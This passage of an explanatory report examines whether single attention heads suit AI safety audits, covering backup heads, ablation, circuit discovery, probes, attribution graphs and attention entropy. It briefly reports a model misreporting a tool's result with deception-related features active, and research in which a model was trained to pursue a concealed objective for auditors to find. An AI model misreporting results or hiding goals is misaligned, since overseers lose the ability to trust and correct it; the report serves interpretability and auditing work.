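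Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these heads. For an auditor looking for redundancy, single ablations are more seriously misleading, because they make heads look unimportant even when the model needs them as a group. A large gradient with a small ablation effect may be a useful sign that a head shares its work with others. It won't reveal a head that isn't yet active, and the evidence comes from very small models.

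### Heads that are active together

An auditor can also look for heads that respond to the same inputs. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, measured how strongly each head focused on a single token in 2,000 texts, and grouped heads whose focus tended to rise and fall together. Xu then zeroed a whole group and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size.

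The clearest success was a group of ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo 1B. Zeroing them cut its accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%, whereas zeroing random groups slightly lowered its loss. Three other groups in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B also passed, one of them weakly. Two of the four tests used artificial repeated sequences. OLMo 1B was right on these only 1% of the time before any ablation, so its result there isn't strong evidence of a working circuit.

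In Pythia 1B, zeroing a group of nine heads lowered the right token's logit by 3.0 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers rebuilt most of the output. A simpler possibility is that all the logits fell by about the same amount, which would leave the probabilities nearly unchanged without any rebuilding. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but the difference between the logit and loss changes doesn't establish self-repair.

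The failure was on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. Xu found no useful groups on ordinary text until sorting the texts by the route they took through the model. One set of texts then yielded a group of 22 heads that was very unlikely to be a chance result. Zeroing these heads improved the model's predictions, most of all on texts outside that set, so heads can evidently act together without forming a circuit.

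Backups may still be easier to spot by co-activation than by their effects. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers, and the ranking reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing any heads. But only three documented backups were in the top eight. Removing those eight heads along with the name movers gave a result further from the documented one (1.79) than removing random heads did. Co-activation is better suited to proposing candidates than to confirming them. Xu's grouping doesn't start from known primary heads, so an auditor could also try using it to propose the set that conditional co-ablation needs.

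### Do circuit searches agree on the main heads?

If the auditor must supply the primary heads, the audit depends heavily on the search that finds them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent (the same components recur across examples of a task) and specific (a circuit matters more for its own task than for others). They ran two gradient-based searches on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, then defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

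These circuits were consistent across examples of a task but barely specific to it. In the median case, 89% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit with one search method, and 78% with the other. With the first method, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With the second, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits of different tasks shared many MLP blocks, and in Llama-3.2-3B the few attention heads common to all tasks had general-purpose roles.

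Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. Zeroing the neurons in a task's circuit hurt that task far more than others, but in the median case only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit.

The two search methods also found different circuits for the same task, and only 23% of the components found by either method were found by both. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. An auditor who ran conditional co-ablation from each circuit could get two different lists of backups.

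Some methods give more consistent results. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained masks for blocks, heads and neurons together, with a penalty for every component kept in the circuit. On IOI, the method removed 76% of GPT-2 small's heads, and the remaining circuit still chose the right name 96% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, five runs with different random starts selected nearly the same heads.

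That is reassuring after the unstable results that Nam and colleagues got from fitting gates, but a stable circuit can still be incomplete. If keeping one of two interchangeable heads incurs a slightly smaller size penalty, every run may keep that head and drop the other. Haider and colleagues judge their circuits mainly by size and by how well they perform alone, and neither measure reveals a missing backup.

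### Which audit claims these methods support

The claim that certain components produce a behaviour has the best support. An auditor can use trained masks to find small sets of heads that perform a task on their own, and compare them with random groups to rule out heads that matter no more than any others. The auditor should also test the heads on unrelated tasks, because Li and Subramani's results suggest that a circuit can be necessary for a behaviour simply because the model needs it for almost everything.

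Conditional co-ablation is most useful for testing the claim that removing certain components removes a behaviour. An auditor can remove the primary heads, then also remove those whose importance has grown, and scan again. The auditor still has to finish by testing the behaviour itself. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and all eight documented backups, GPT-2 small still got 71% of IOI prompts right. Removing the name movers and GradDrop's top eight heads, none of them a documented backup, reduced this to 18%, but did more damage to predictions on unrelated text. The best heads to remove to stop a behaviour may therefore not be the backups.

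None of these methods can show that a mechanism is absent. Conditional co-ablation starts by removing heads the auditor has already found, so it can't be used when the auditor suspects a hidden objective but has found no heads behind it. A scan that finds nothing supports only the claim that no other single head became much more important on the tested prompts when these particular heads were removed. That would be evidence against backups like those in the IOI circuit, but not against two interchangeable backups or a mechanism that none of the prompts activated.

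## Is the single attention head the right unit for a safety audit?

Most of the research described so far treats the head as the unit to score, remove or rule out. The internal evidence in Anthropic's 2026 safety audits rests mainly on other units. A known drawback of heads is that one head can have several unrelated functions and several heads may share one function, so the number of heads behind a behaviour can be misleading.

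### What auditors have looked at inside models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several methods the company used to investigate odd behaviour before release. One was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few features, which are directions that each tend to stand for a recognisable concept. Another was the attribution graph, which traces how features at earlier tokens and layers led to the output on one prompt.

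In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors checked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. In their attribution graph, attention to the tool's result competed with attention to an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question, and the worked-out answer had the stronger effect. Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted 491 in order to deceive. But deception features also became active after the model wrote 491, and Anthropic thinks the model then recognised that its report was misleading.

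In its account of this case, Anthropic identifies features and token positions but not the heads that carried either answer, and it reports no experiment in which the auditors blocked one of the routes. The graph is therefore evidence about what contributed to the answer on this prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model would still have written 491 with one route blocked.

Features were also the main internal evidence in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, with methods that included SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. These methods don't require knowing which heads carry out the objective.

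By June 2026, Anthropic was relying more on probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of something specific, such as dishonesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the company ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. A second tool translated activations into short plain-language descriptions. In some cases of bad behaviour, the activations suggested that the model was aware it was doing something off-limits, although Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong.

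Redundant heads are less of a problem for probes than for ablation. All heads write to the same residual stream, so a probe can detect a signal whichever head wrote it, as long as backup heads write it in a similar form. But a probe doesn't locate the mechanism, so it can't support a claim that removing certain components would remove a behaviour.

### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Early attribution graphs left out much of what heads do. To keep the influence of one feature on another linear, researchers treated each head's attention weights as fixed and summed the contributions of all the heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".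 The original graph showed that the model copied the name from its earlier mention, but not why it attended to that mention.

Their solution relies on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If the stream at position $i$ is a sum of features $u_a$, and the stream at position $j$ is a sum of features $v_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top = \sum_a \sum_b (u_a W_Q)(v_b W_K)^\top$$

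Each term measures how strongly one pair of features draws the head's attention from $i$ to $j$. In practice, other terms account for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues also split each connection in the graph by head, so an auditor can check which heads carried it.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names in the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical aunts' names.

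Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect the cause is the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending when an earlier one stops. So an auditor who works with features still has to deal with backups. The auditor can't detect such backups in a graph with fixed attention, because the heads in it can't change where they attend.

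Anthropic cites this work as the basis for its attribution graphs of Opus 4.6, so its auditors had a way to explain attention. But the published account of the tool case doesn't explain why the model attended to its own earlier answer. The method also explains each token's score separately, although the softmax makes tokens compete for attention. A full explanation would therefore also have to cover why the model attended less to the tool's result.

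### One head with several functions

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, re-examined an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that previous work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On more varied text, the head had three unrelated functions:

- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which was the known function.
- It connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".
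- It connects the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three functions, which makes it unlikely that they are really one.

A head like this can be redundant for one function but not for another. Suppose another head could take over the years but none could take over the line widths. An auditor who tested the head only on dates would conclude that it had a backup, while testing it only on line breaks would lead to the opposite conclusion.

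Auditors could also make the opposite mistake and see several functions where a head has one broad function, if each of them studied it on a different task. Earlier work had identified a head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues looked at the text on which this head was most active, none of it was multiple choice. The head seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, including speakers' names in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that it has one broad function, but they aren't fully convinced because they checked only a handful of examples.

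When a model has too few heads, one head can end up serving several functions. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained a small attention model on several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task had its own pair, one in a positive role and one in a negative role. With only three heads for two tasks, one head took the negative role in the first task and the positive role in the second. Voita and colleagues found something similar when they pruned a translation model and its positional heads began to track syntax. Pruning can therefore leave a model with fewer heads that are each harder to describe.

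### One function across several heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term attention superposition for the idea that one of a model's basic attention functions may involve several heads, and one head may take part in several functions. Luger and colleagues add that a head can have several functions without superposition, because it can write the output of each to a different direction. A neuron writes to only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

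Several studies have found functions that appear to be shared between heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active for a short stretch after the word "Which". Three heads in the same layer each accounted for more than 10% of the feature's variation. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests that the name movers in the IOI circuit might be another example. If so, the best-known group of overlapping heads would be a single function split across several heads.

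A small model that learns from examples in its prompt also provides some indirect evidence. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads in the model's second layer never gave the right token more than about 80% of their attention on average. If each head worked alone, making one focus more sharply should have helped, but with the other heads active, it often made the model worse. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

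How common shared functions are depends on the definition. He, Wang and colleagues report that about 25% of the attention units they extracted are spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues, writing a year later, require a function that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together, and they say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. One of He, Wang and colleagues' units repeats the word "you" and is split almost equally between two heads in Pythia-160M. Both are recognisable induction heads, so the unit counts as shared under the first definition but probably not under the second.

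Heads that share a function can look redundant when they aren't. Suppose five heads each add 0.4 to the answer's logit. An auditor who ignores any head whose removal lowers the logit by less than 0.5, as in the toy case, would set aside all five. Removing them together lowers the logit by 2.0, the sum of the separate losses, so the interaction term is zero and no head compensates for another. The auditor would miss a function that needs all five heads, and a search for backup heads would find none.

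### Splitting heads into smaller units

One approach is to split a head's weight matrices into their singular directions. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each part reads from one direction, $u_k$, and writes to one direction, $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split all the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small into such parts. They gave each part a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions unchanged while setting as many masks as possible to 0.

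On the IOI task, closing about 91% of the directions left a reduced model that gave the same answer as the full model on 77% of prompts, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task where the answer must be larger than a number in the prompt, 95% of the directions were closed, but the two models gave the same answer only 33% of the time. That task often has many acceptable answers, so the low agreement may overstate the damage.

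They also examined individual directions within L9H6, one of the three name movers. One separates names from actions such as "went" and "gave", another responds strongly to names, and a third marks the first token of the text. This suggests that "name mover" describes only part of what the head computes.

The masks stayed open for several directions in the backup name movers, even with the name movers intact. Detecting backups this way would be useful for audits, but these backups aren't fully dormant, so the result is little evidence about heads that are. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also caution that they have no formal justification for assuming that each singular direction corresponds to a meaningful function. A function could just as well be spread across several directions.

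A second approach trains a replacement for the whole attention layer. Lorsa, a method from He, Wang and colleagues, replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 smaller ones. Each small head writes to a single direction, and only 64 are active at any token. Many were specialised versions of known heads, such as an induction head for surnames.

Researchers found small heads in Llama-3.1-8B that divide up arithmetic. For "36+62=", three of them jointly identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. Ablating one original head would be unlikely to reveal this division of labour.

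Counting mechanisms is also difficult with Lorsa. Luger and colleagues point out that copying a word involves many output directions, so methods that allow one direction per unit split copying into many units, which an auditor could mistake for separate mechanisms. Groups of Lorsa units also share queries and keys, so they aren't fully independent. And because Lorsa works on one layer at a time, it can't identify a function that spans layers, such as the one most of the IOI backups share with the name movers.

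Other methods split only the part of a head that determines where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components. A head attends strongly when the features in a query and a key line up within one of these components. An auditor could use this to check whether two heads that attend to the same token do so for the same reason.

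The newest of these methods needs little training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, so each unit reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. At the same accuracy, the method needed less than 1% of the data used by competing methods, and its circuits had fewer connections. In most tests, including those on a 27-billion-parameter model, they replaced a single MLP matrix. They replaced attention matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they had to fine-tune the result, so there is less evidence on heads than on MLPs.

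### Repeat audits

Developers test a model several times during training, and an audit that names specific heads can be out of date by the next test. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters during pretraining. Some heads lost their roles and other heads took them over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. An overseer who kept watching the original head would see its activity fade and might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the behaviour.

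Backup heads may make such exchanges easier, because a second head can already perform part of the first head's function. Somani's experiment, in which further training moved a mechanism into a later head, is consistent with this. However, Tigges and colleagues studied pretraining, when a model changes most, so two audits shortly before release might find fewer exchanges.

Features may stay valid across training for longer than lists of heads do. Anthropic trained its SAE on one post-training snapshot of Opus 4.6 and checked it on others, and the reconstruction error and number of active features remained stable. This suggests that the same features still described the residual stream, although different heads could have been writing them.

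An auditor who works with heads can partly solve the problem by recording how to find each head as well as its position. For the name movers, the record could describe where they attend and what they copy. The auditor would then repeat the search on each snapshot for both main and backup heads, since a backup in one snapshot might be the main head in the next.

### The case for keeping heads

Attention heads are few and easy to test. Kadem and Zheng point out that heads compute attention in parallel, so researchers can ablate one and leave the rest working. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but the matrices of those heads have 18,576 singular directions. An auditor who needs to test combinations could test every pair of heads in minutes at the speed that Gong and colleagues achieved. Testing all of the roughly 173 million pairs of directions would take about 40 days, assuming that each ablation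 takes equally long.

The architecture also fixes what counts as a head. Two auditors who refer to L10H7 mean the same component, and one can repeat the other's ablation exactly. Units from a trained replacement depend on the training data and on how many units the researchers allowed. Singular directions don't have this problem, since they are computed from the weights.

Heads also have an advantage for claims that a mechanism is absent, because together with the MLP layers and the embeddings, they account for everything the model writes to the residual stream. Lorsa and sparse weight decomposition only approximate the original computation. An auditor who checked every unit in such an approximation and found nothing would still have to rule out a mechanism in the part that the approximation misses.

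Luger and colleagues expect heads to be harder to interpret than the units researchers may eventually find, and study heads in the meantime. An auditor could use heads to search for the main components and their backups, then split the few heads that matter into finer units, such as directions or pairs of features, to find out which of their functions is involved. The first step could miss a function spread thinly over many heads, so the auditor should also remove heads in groups.

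## What is attention entropy collapse, and what does it say about redundancy?

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. An auditor can compute it for every head in one ordinary run of the model, whereas testing for redundancy by removing heads in groups takes many runs. But a head's entropy is weak evidence of whether another head could replace it. Very low entropy tends to accompany failures in training, but it doesn't necessarily mean a head is defective, since many useful heads also concentrate their attention.

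For a head at position $i$, the entropy of its attention weights is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Suppose a head can attend to eight tokens. If it gives each a weight of 1/8, its entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08 nats, the highest possible value. If it puts 0.93 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, its entropy is about 0.39 nats. If it puts all its attention on one token, its entropy is 0.

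### Low entropy and unstable training

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked attention entropy while they trained transformers on images, speech, translation and text. When training became unstable, with the loss swinging up and down or diverging, entropy tended to fall close to zero at the same time. They called this pathologically low entropy "entropy collapse".

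To test the connection, they abruptly sharpened an image model's attention by multiplying all the scores by ten before the softmax. Early in training, this dropped entropy to near zero and made training unstable, but when they did it later, the model recovered, with lower final accuracy. They still consider it unclear whether entropy collapse causes the instability.

They also proved how low entropy can go for weights of a given size. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of $W_K W_Q^\top$ (the most it can lengthen any vector) times the spectral norm of $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors. For $T$ tokens,

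$$H_i \ge \ln\bigl(1 + (T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of a head that gives one token the largest weight and each of the others $\beta$ times as much. The head with attention weights of 0.93 and 0.01 fits this pattern, with $\sigma$ at about 4.2. For eight tokens, the minimum entropy is 1.98 nats when $\sigma$ is 1, 0.21 when it is 5 and 0.002 when it is 10. Large weights therefore make collapse possible but not inevitable, since a head with large weights can still spread its attention evenly if the keys are all alike.

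The remedy that Zhai and colleagues proposed, σReparam, controls the spectral norm of every weight matrix directly:

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\, W$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the matrix's spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a single learned number. Dividing the matrix by its norm and multiplying by $\gamma$ lets the norm of the result grow only as fast as training changes $\gamma$. Of eight training set-ups tested for an image model, seven diverged without σReparam and none diverged with it. σReparam also stabilised a translation model with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, which had diverged in two of three runs without it. But the one successful run without σReparam scored 29.2 BLEU, against an average of 28.0 with it.

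σReparam did not keep attention diffuse. In the image model, entropy was higher than without it but still fell steadily throughout training. A fall in entropy is normal as heads learn what to attend to, and it can be fast. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), entropy dropped rapidly in the first few hundred steps, then partly recovered and stabilised.

### How current models limit attention scores

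Newer language models mostly adjust the queries and keys instead of every weight matrix. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes query-key normalisation (QK-Norm) as a common component of current models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. QK-Norm rescales each query and key to a standard length before multiplying them, so the attention scores can't grow simply because the vectors get longer.

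QK-Norm changes how heads select tokens. Without it, a longer query makes a head's attention sharper, and a longer key makes a token's scores more extreme for every query. Tao and colleagues shuffled the lengths of keys between texts in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model but by only 0.00012 in the one with QK-Norm. So an auditor who knows how a head in GPT-2 selects tokens can't assume that a similar head in Qwen 3 selects them the same way.

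Moonshot AI's one-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 uses another method, QK-Clip. Whenever a head's largest score passes 100 during training, QK-Clip shrinks that head's query and key weights (*Kimi K2* technical report, 2025). For example, if the largest score is 400, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100. In an earlier test without clipping, scores quickly exceeded 1,000, but only in a small subset of heads, so the developers clip each head separately.

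They rejected QK-Norm because their attention design saves memory by not storing full keys. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the two can work together if the model stores one extra number per token for each group of heads. In its 400-million-parameter models, QK-Norm averaged 46.3 on benchmarks, against 44.8 for QK-Clip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest design also normalises queries and compressed keys.

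These methods prevent runaway growth in the scores, but a head can still concentrate its attention. If one of eight tokens scores 10 higher than the rest, it receives more than 99.9% of the attention, and a limit of 100 easily allows that gap. A model trained with these methods can therefore contain many heads with very low entropy.

### Rank collapse

In rank collapse, which is almost the opposite problem, attention becomes so uniform that all tokens end up with nearly the same vector. An attention matrix has one row of weights per position, and its rank is the number of independent rows. Three simple patterns over eight tokens show that rank and entropy vary separately.

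| Where each token attends | Entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| only to itself | 0 | 8 |
| only to the first token | 0 | 1 |
| equally to all eight | 2.08 | 1 |

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derive both collapses from the scale of the query and key weights at the start of training. In the limit of very long texts, attention changes sharply at a threshold scale. Below it, attention is nearly uniform, which leads to rank collapse, and above it, each token attends to a few others at random, which is entropy collapse. In their experiments, 60-layer models that started in either condition failed to learn. Small initial query and key weights worked only if the connections that carry each token's own vector past the attention layer were strong enough to keep the tokens distinct.

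Tokens can also become alike in a trained model. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained GPT-2 Medium from scratch on Wikipedia text and found that the most common cosine similarity between tokens in its middle and last layers was about 1. When they passed attention scores from layer to layer, the tokens stayed much more distinct.

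The sources disagree about whether entropy collapse also lowers the rank of the attention matrix. Zhai and colleagues describe the rank as staying high. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) distinguishes a "benign" collapse, in which each token attends almost only to itself and training continues normally, from a "malignant" one, in which attention is both concentrated and low in rank and training crashes. By this account, near-zero entropy alone doesn't show that training has gone wrong.

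### Heads that attend to the first token

A head that uses the first token as an attention sink also has very low entropy. Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend somewhere. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, attending to it lets the head write almost nothing.

Many such heads are dispensable for answering multiple-choice questions. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that removing any one head with a strong first-token sink from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B barely changed accuracy on MMLU. Removing the quarter of Llama's heads with the strongest sinks lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests only from 67.3% to 63.1%. But it also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 20.6, so those heads mattered considerably for predicting text.

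A strong sink doesn't show whether a head matters. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found heads with similar sink scores whose removal had opposite effects on performance. This may be partly because heads use sinks selectively. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the same head can do something useful for some tokens and suppress its output for others. In one experiment, a single head trained on a task that required it to act only under certain conditions learned to use a sink the rest of the time.

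Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite a related case in Llama-2-7B, where removing a head made no difference on Wikipedia text but could matter on GitHub text. A backup head might also look inactive because it attends to the first token until the main head fails.

Some recent designs give heads other ways to output nothing. Gated attention multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the input, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) calls it widely used in frontier models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a comparison in which adding a gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A head in such a model can have a normal-looking attention pattern and still output nothing because its gate is closed, so an auditor has to check the gate as well.

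DeepSeek-V4 instead gives each head a learned sink score that competes with the real tokens in the softmax, so the weights on those tokens can sum to nearly zero. Entropy computed from these weights can be misleading. If a head spreads 2% of its attention evenly over eight tokens and the sink takes the rest, applying the formula to the eight weights gives 0.12 nats, as if the head were sharply focused. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 2.08 nats. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, so checking the learned sink alone isn't enough.

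### Heads that resemble each other

Entropy describes one head at a time, so it can't measure how similar two heads are. If eight heads each put 0.93 of their attention on a different one of eight tokens and spread the rest evenly, they all have an entropy of 0.39, but the cosine similarity between any two attention patterns is only 0.02. If the eight heads instead attend equally to all the tokens, they have the highest possible entropy and identical patterns. Even then, they may not be duplicates, because their value and output matrices can copy different information from the same tokens.

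A model's heads can therefore attend to very different places when they all have low entropy, but not when they all have high entropy. For the same reason, the average entropy of a model's heads is a poor measure of redundancy.

### Entropy as a guide to pruning

Many heads with known roles, such as positional heads and name movers, have concentrated attention. If this is typical, removing the heads with the most concentrated attention first should do more damage than removing heads at random.

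Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, tested this on BERT as part of a study of pruning. They combined entropy with the gradient-based importance score from Michel and colleagues:

$$\text{score}_h = \alpha\,\hat I_h + (1 - \alpha)\bigl(1 - \hat H_h\bigr)$$

$\hat I_h$ is the head's importance and $\hat H_h$ its entropy, both rescaled from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method removes the heads with the lowest scores, so a head can be kept either because the loss is sensitive to it or because its attention is concentrated. The table gives the average score on eight language tasks, which is 86.8 for the full model.

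| Heads removed | At random | Most concentrated first | Least important first | Lowest combined score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

When 10% of heads are removed, the choice of heads hardly matters. At 30% and 50%, removing the most concentrated heads first is clearly worse than choosing at random, which suggests that BERT needs many of them. Adding entropy to the importance score improves the result by 0.7 points at 30% and 1.9 at 50%.

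The improvement is less general than it looks from the averages. More than half of the gain at 50% pruning comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rises from 59.5 to 68.5. Choi and colleagues also tune $\alpha$ for each task and amount of pruning. A value close to 1 gives almost the same ranking as importance alone, so a well-tuned combination should seldom do much worse than importance alone. However, they also report gains of up to 10.5% in average accuracy in Llama-2-7B.

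These results seem to conflict with those on sinks, where removing concentrated heads did little harm. Both kinds of head have equally low entropy, but the results may differ because the heads concentrate on different things. Choi and colleagues show examples of pruned heads that focused on words expressing sentiment in a sentiment task, whereas a sink head focuses on a token with almost no content.

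### Entropy and backup heads

An auditor can use entropy to choose which heads to study more closely, as long as they then check which tokens a concentrated head attends to and how much it writes. High entropy doesn't mean a head is inactive either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not count diffuse heads as inactive because these heads are common in early layers, which tend to be important.

Changes in attention during training may also help an auditor decide where to look. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning that tracks a measure of sink behaviour in each head. Its developers noticed that harmful fine-tuning increased the number of heads for which this measure was positive. Tracking the measure could direct an auditor to particular heads, but it wouldn't establish what they do.

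Entropy is a poor way to find backups, even after an auditor has removed the main heads. When the name movers in GPT-2 small are missing, the backup name movers attend more to the name they should copy. If a head moved 0.93 of its attention from the first token to "Mary", its behavior would change, but its entropy would stay at 0.39. Comparing the attention weights would reveal the change.

Preventing entropy collapse probably doesn't remove redundancy. Qwen 3 uses QK-Norm, yet *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that removing an eighth of Qwen3-4B's heads lowered average accuracy only from 64.9% to 64.3%. That result concerns dispensable heads. It doesn't show whether models trained with entropy control have fewer backup heads, and Zhai and colleagues' measurements of stability and accuracy can't show this either.

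Preventing entropy collapse could plausibly either reduce or increase redundancy. A head that collapses early onto a few fixed tokens may never learn anything useful, so preventing collapse could leave fewer idle heads. But those heads might learn functions that other heads already have, which would give the model more backups. To find out, researchers could train the same model with and without entropy control, then remove the main heads for a task and measure how much the remaining heads compensate.

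## How are models trained to have more diverse heads, and what changes?

Preventing entropy collapse doesn't stop heads from duplicating each other, and ordinary training seems to make them more similar in some respects. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a head's query, key and value vectors for a token can often be reconstructed as weighted sums of the corresponding vectors from a few other heads, usually in the same layer. This reconstruction barely works in an untrained model, but it became much more accurate during the pretraining of OLMo-2.

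Researchers have tried to make attention heads more diverse by adding a penalty to the training loss, replacing the softmax, or limiting how heads exchange information. These methods usually make heads less similar on some measure, but one head may still be able to replace another.

### Penalties on similar heads

An early attempt came from Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*. They trained translation models to maximise the log-likelihood of the right translation plus a disagreement score. For the $H$ heads in a layer, the score is

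$$D = -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how similar heads $i$ and $j$ are. They tried three versions of it:

$$s^{\text{values}}_{ij} = \cos(V^i, V^j), \qquad s^{\text{positions}}_{ij} = \sum_{q,k} A^i_{qk}\, A^j_{qk}, \qquad s^{\text{outputs}}_{ij} = \cos(O^i, O^j)$$

$V^i$ holds head $i$'s value vectors, $A^i_{qk}$ is the weight the head gives to token $k$ at position $q$, and $O^i$ is the head's output before the output matrix is applied. The first version penalises heads for extracting similar information from the tokens, the second for attending to the same tokens, and the third for producing similar outputs.

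The table shows Li and colleagues' results from applying each penalty to the encoder of a Chinese–English model with eight heads per layer. They report the disagreement scores as $e^D$, so higher values mean more disagreement.

| Penalty on | BLEU | Disagreement of values | Disagreement of positions | Disagreement of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 24.13 | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| values | 24.64 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
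| positions | 24.42 | 0.882 | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| outputs | 24.78 | 0.989 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

The output penalty improved translation most and the position penalty least. Using all three penalties together gave a score of 24.60, lower than the output penalty alone. On English–German, the output penalty raised a small model's score from 27.64 to 28.51, close to the 28.58 of a larger model trained without it.

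The other columns are more interesting to an auditor because they show that a model can become much more diverse in one respect without changing in another. The position penalty made heads attend to different places but left their outputs as similar as before, and the output penalty did the reverse.

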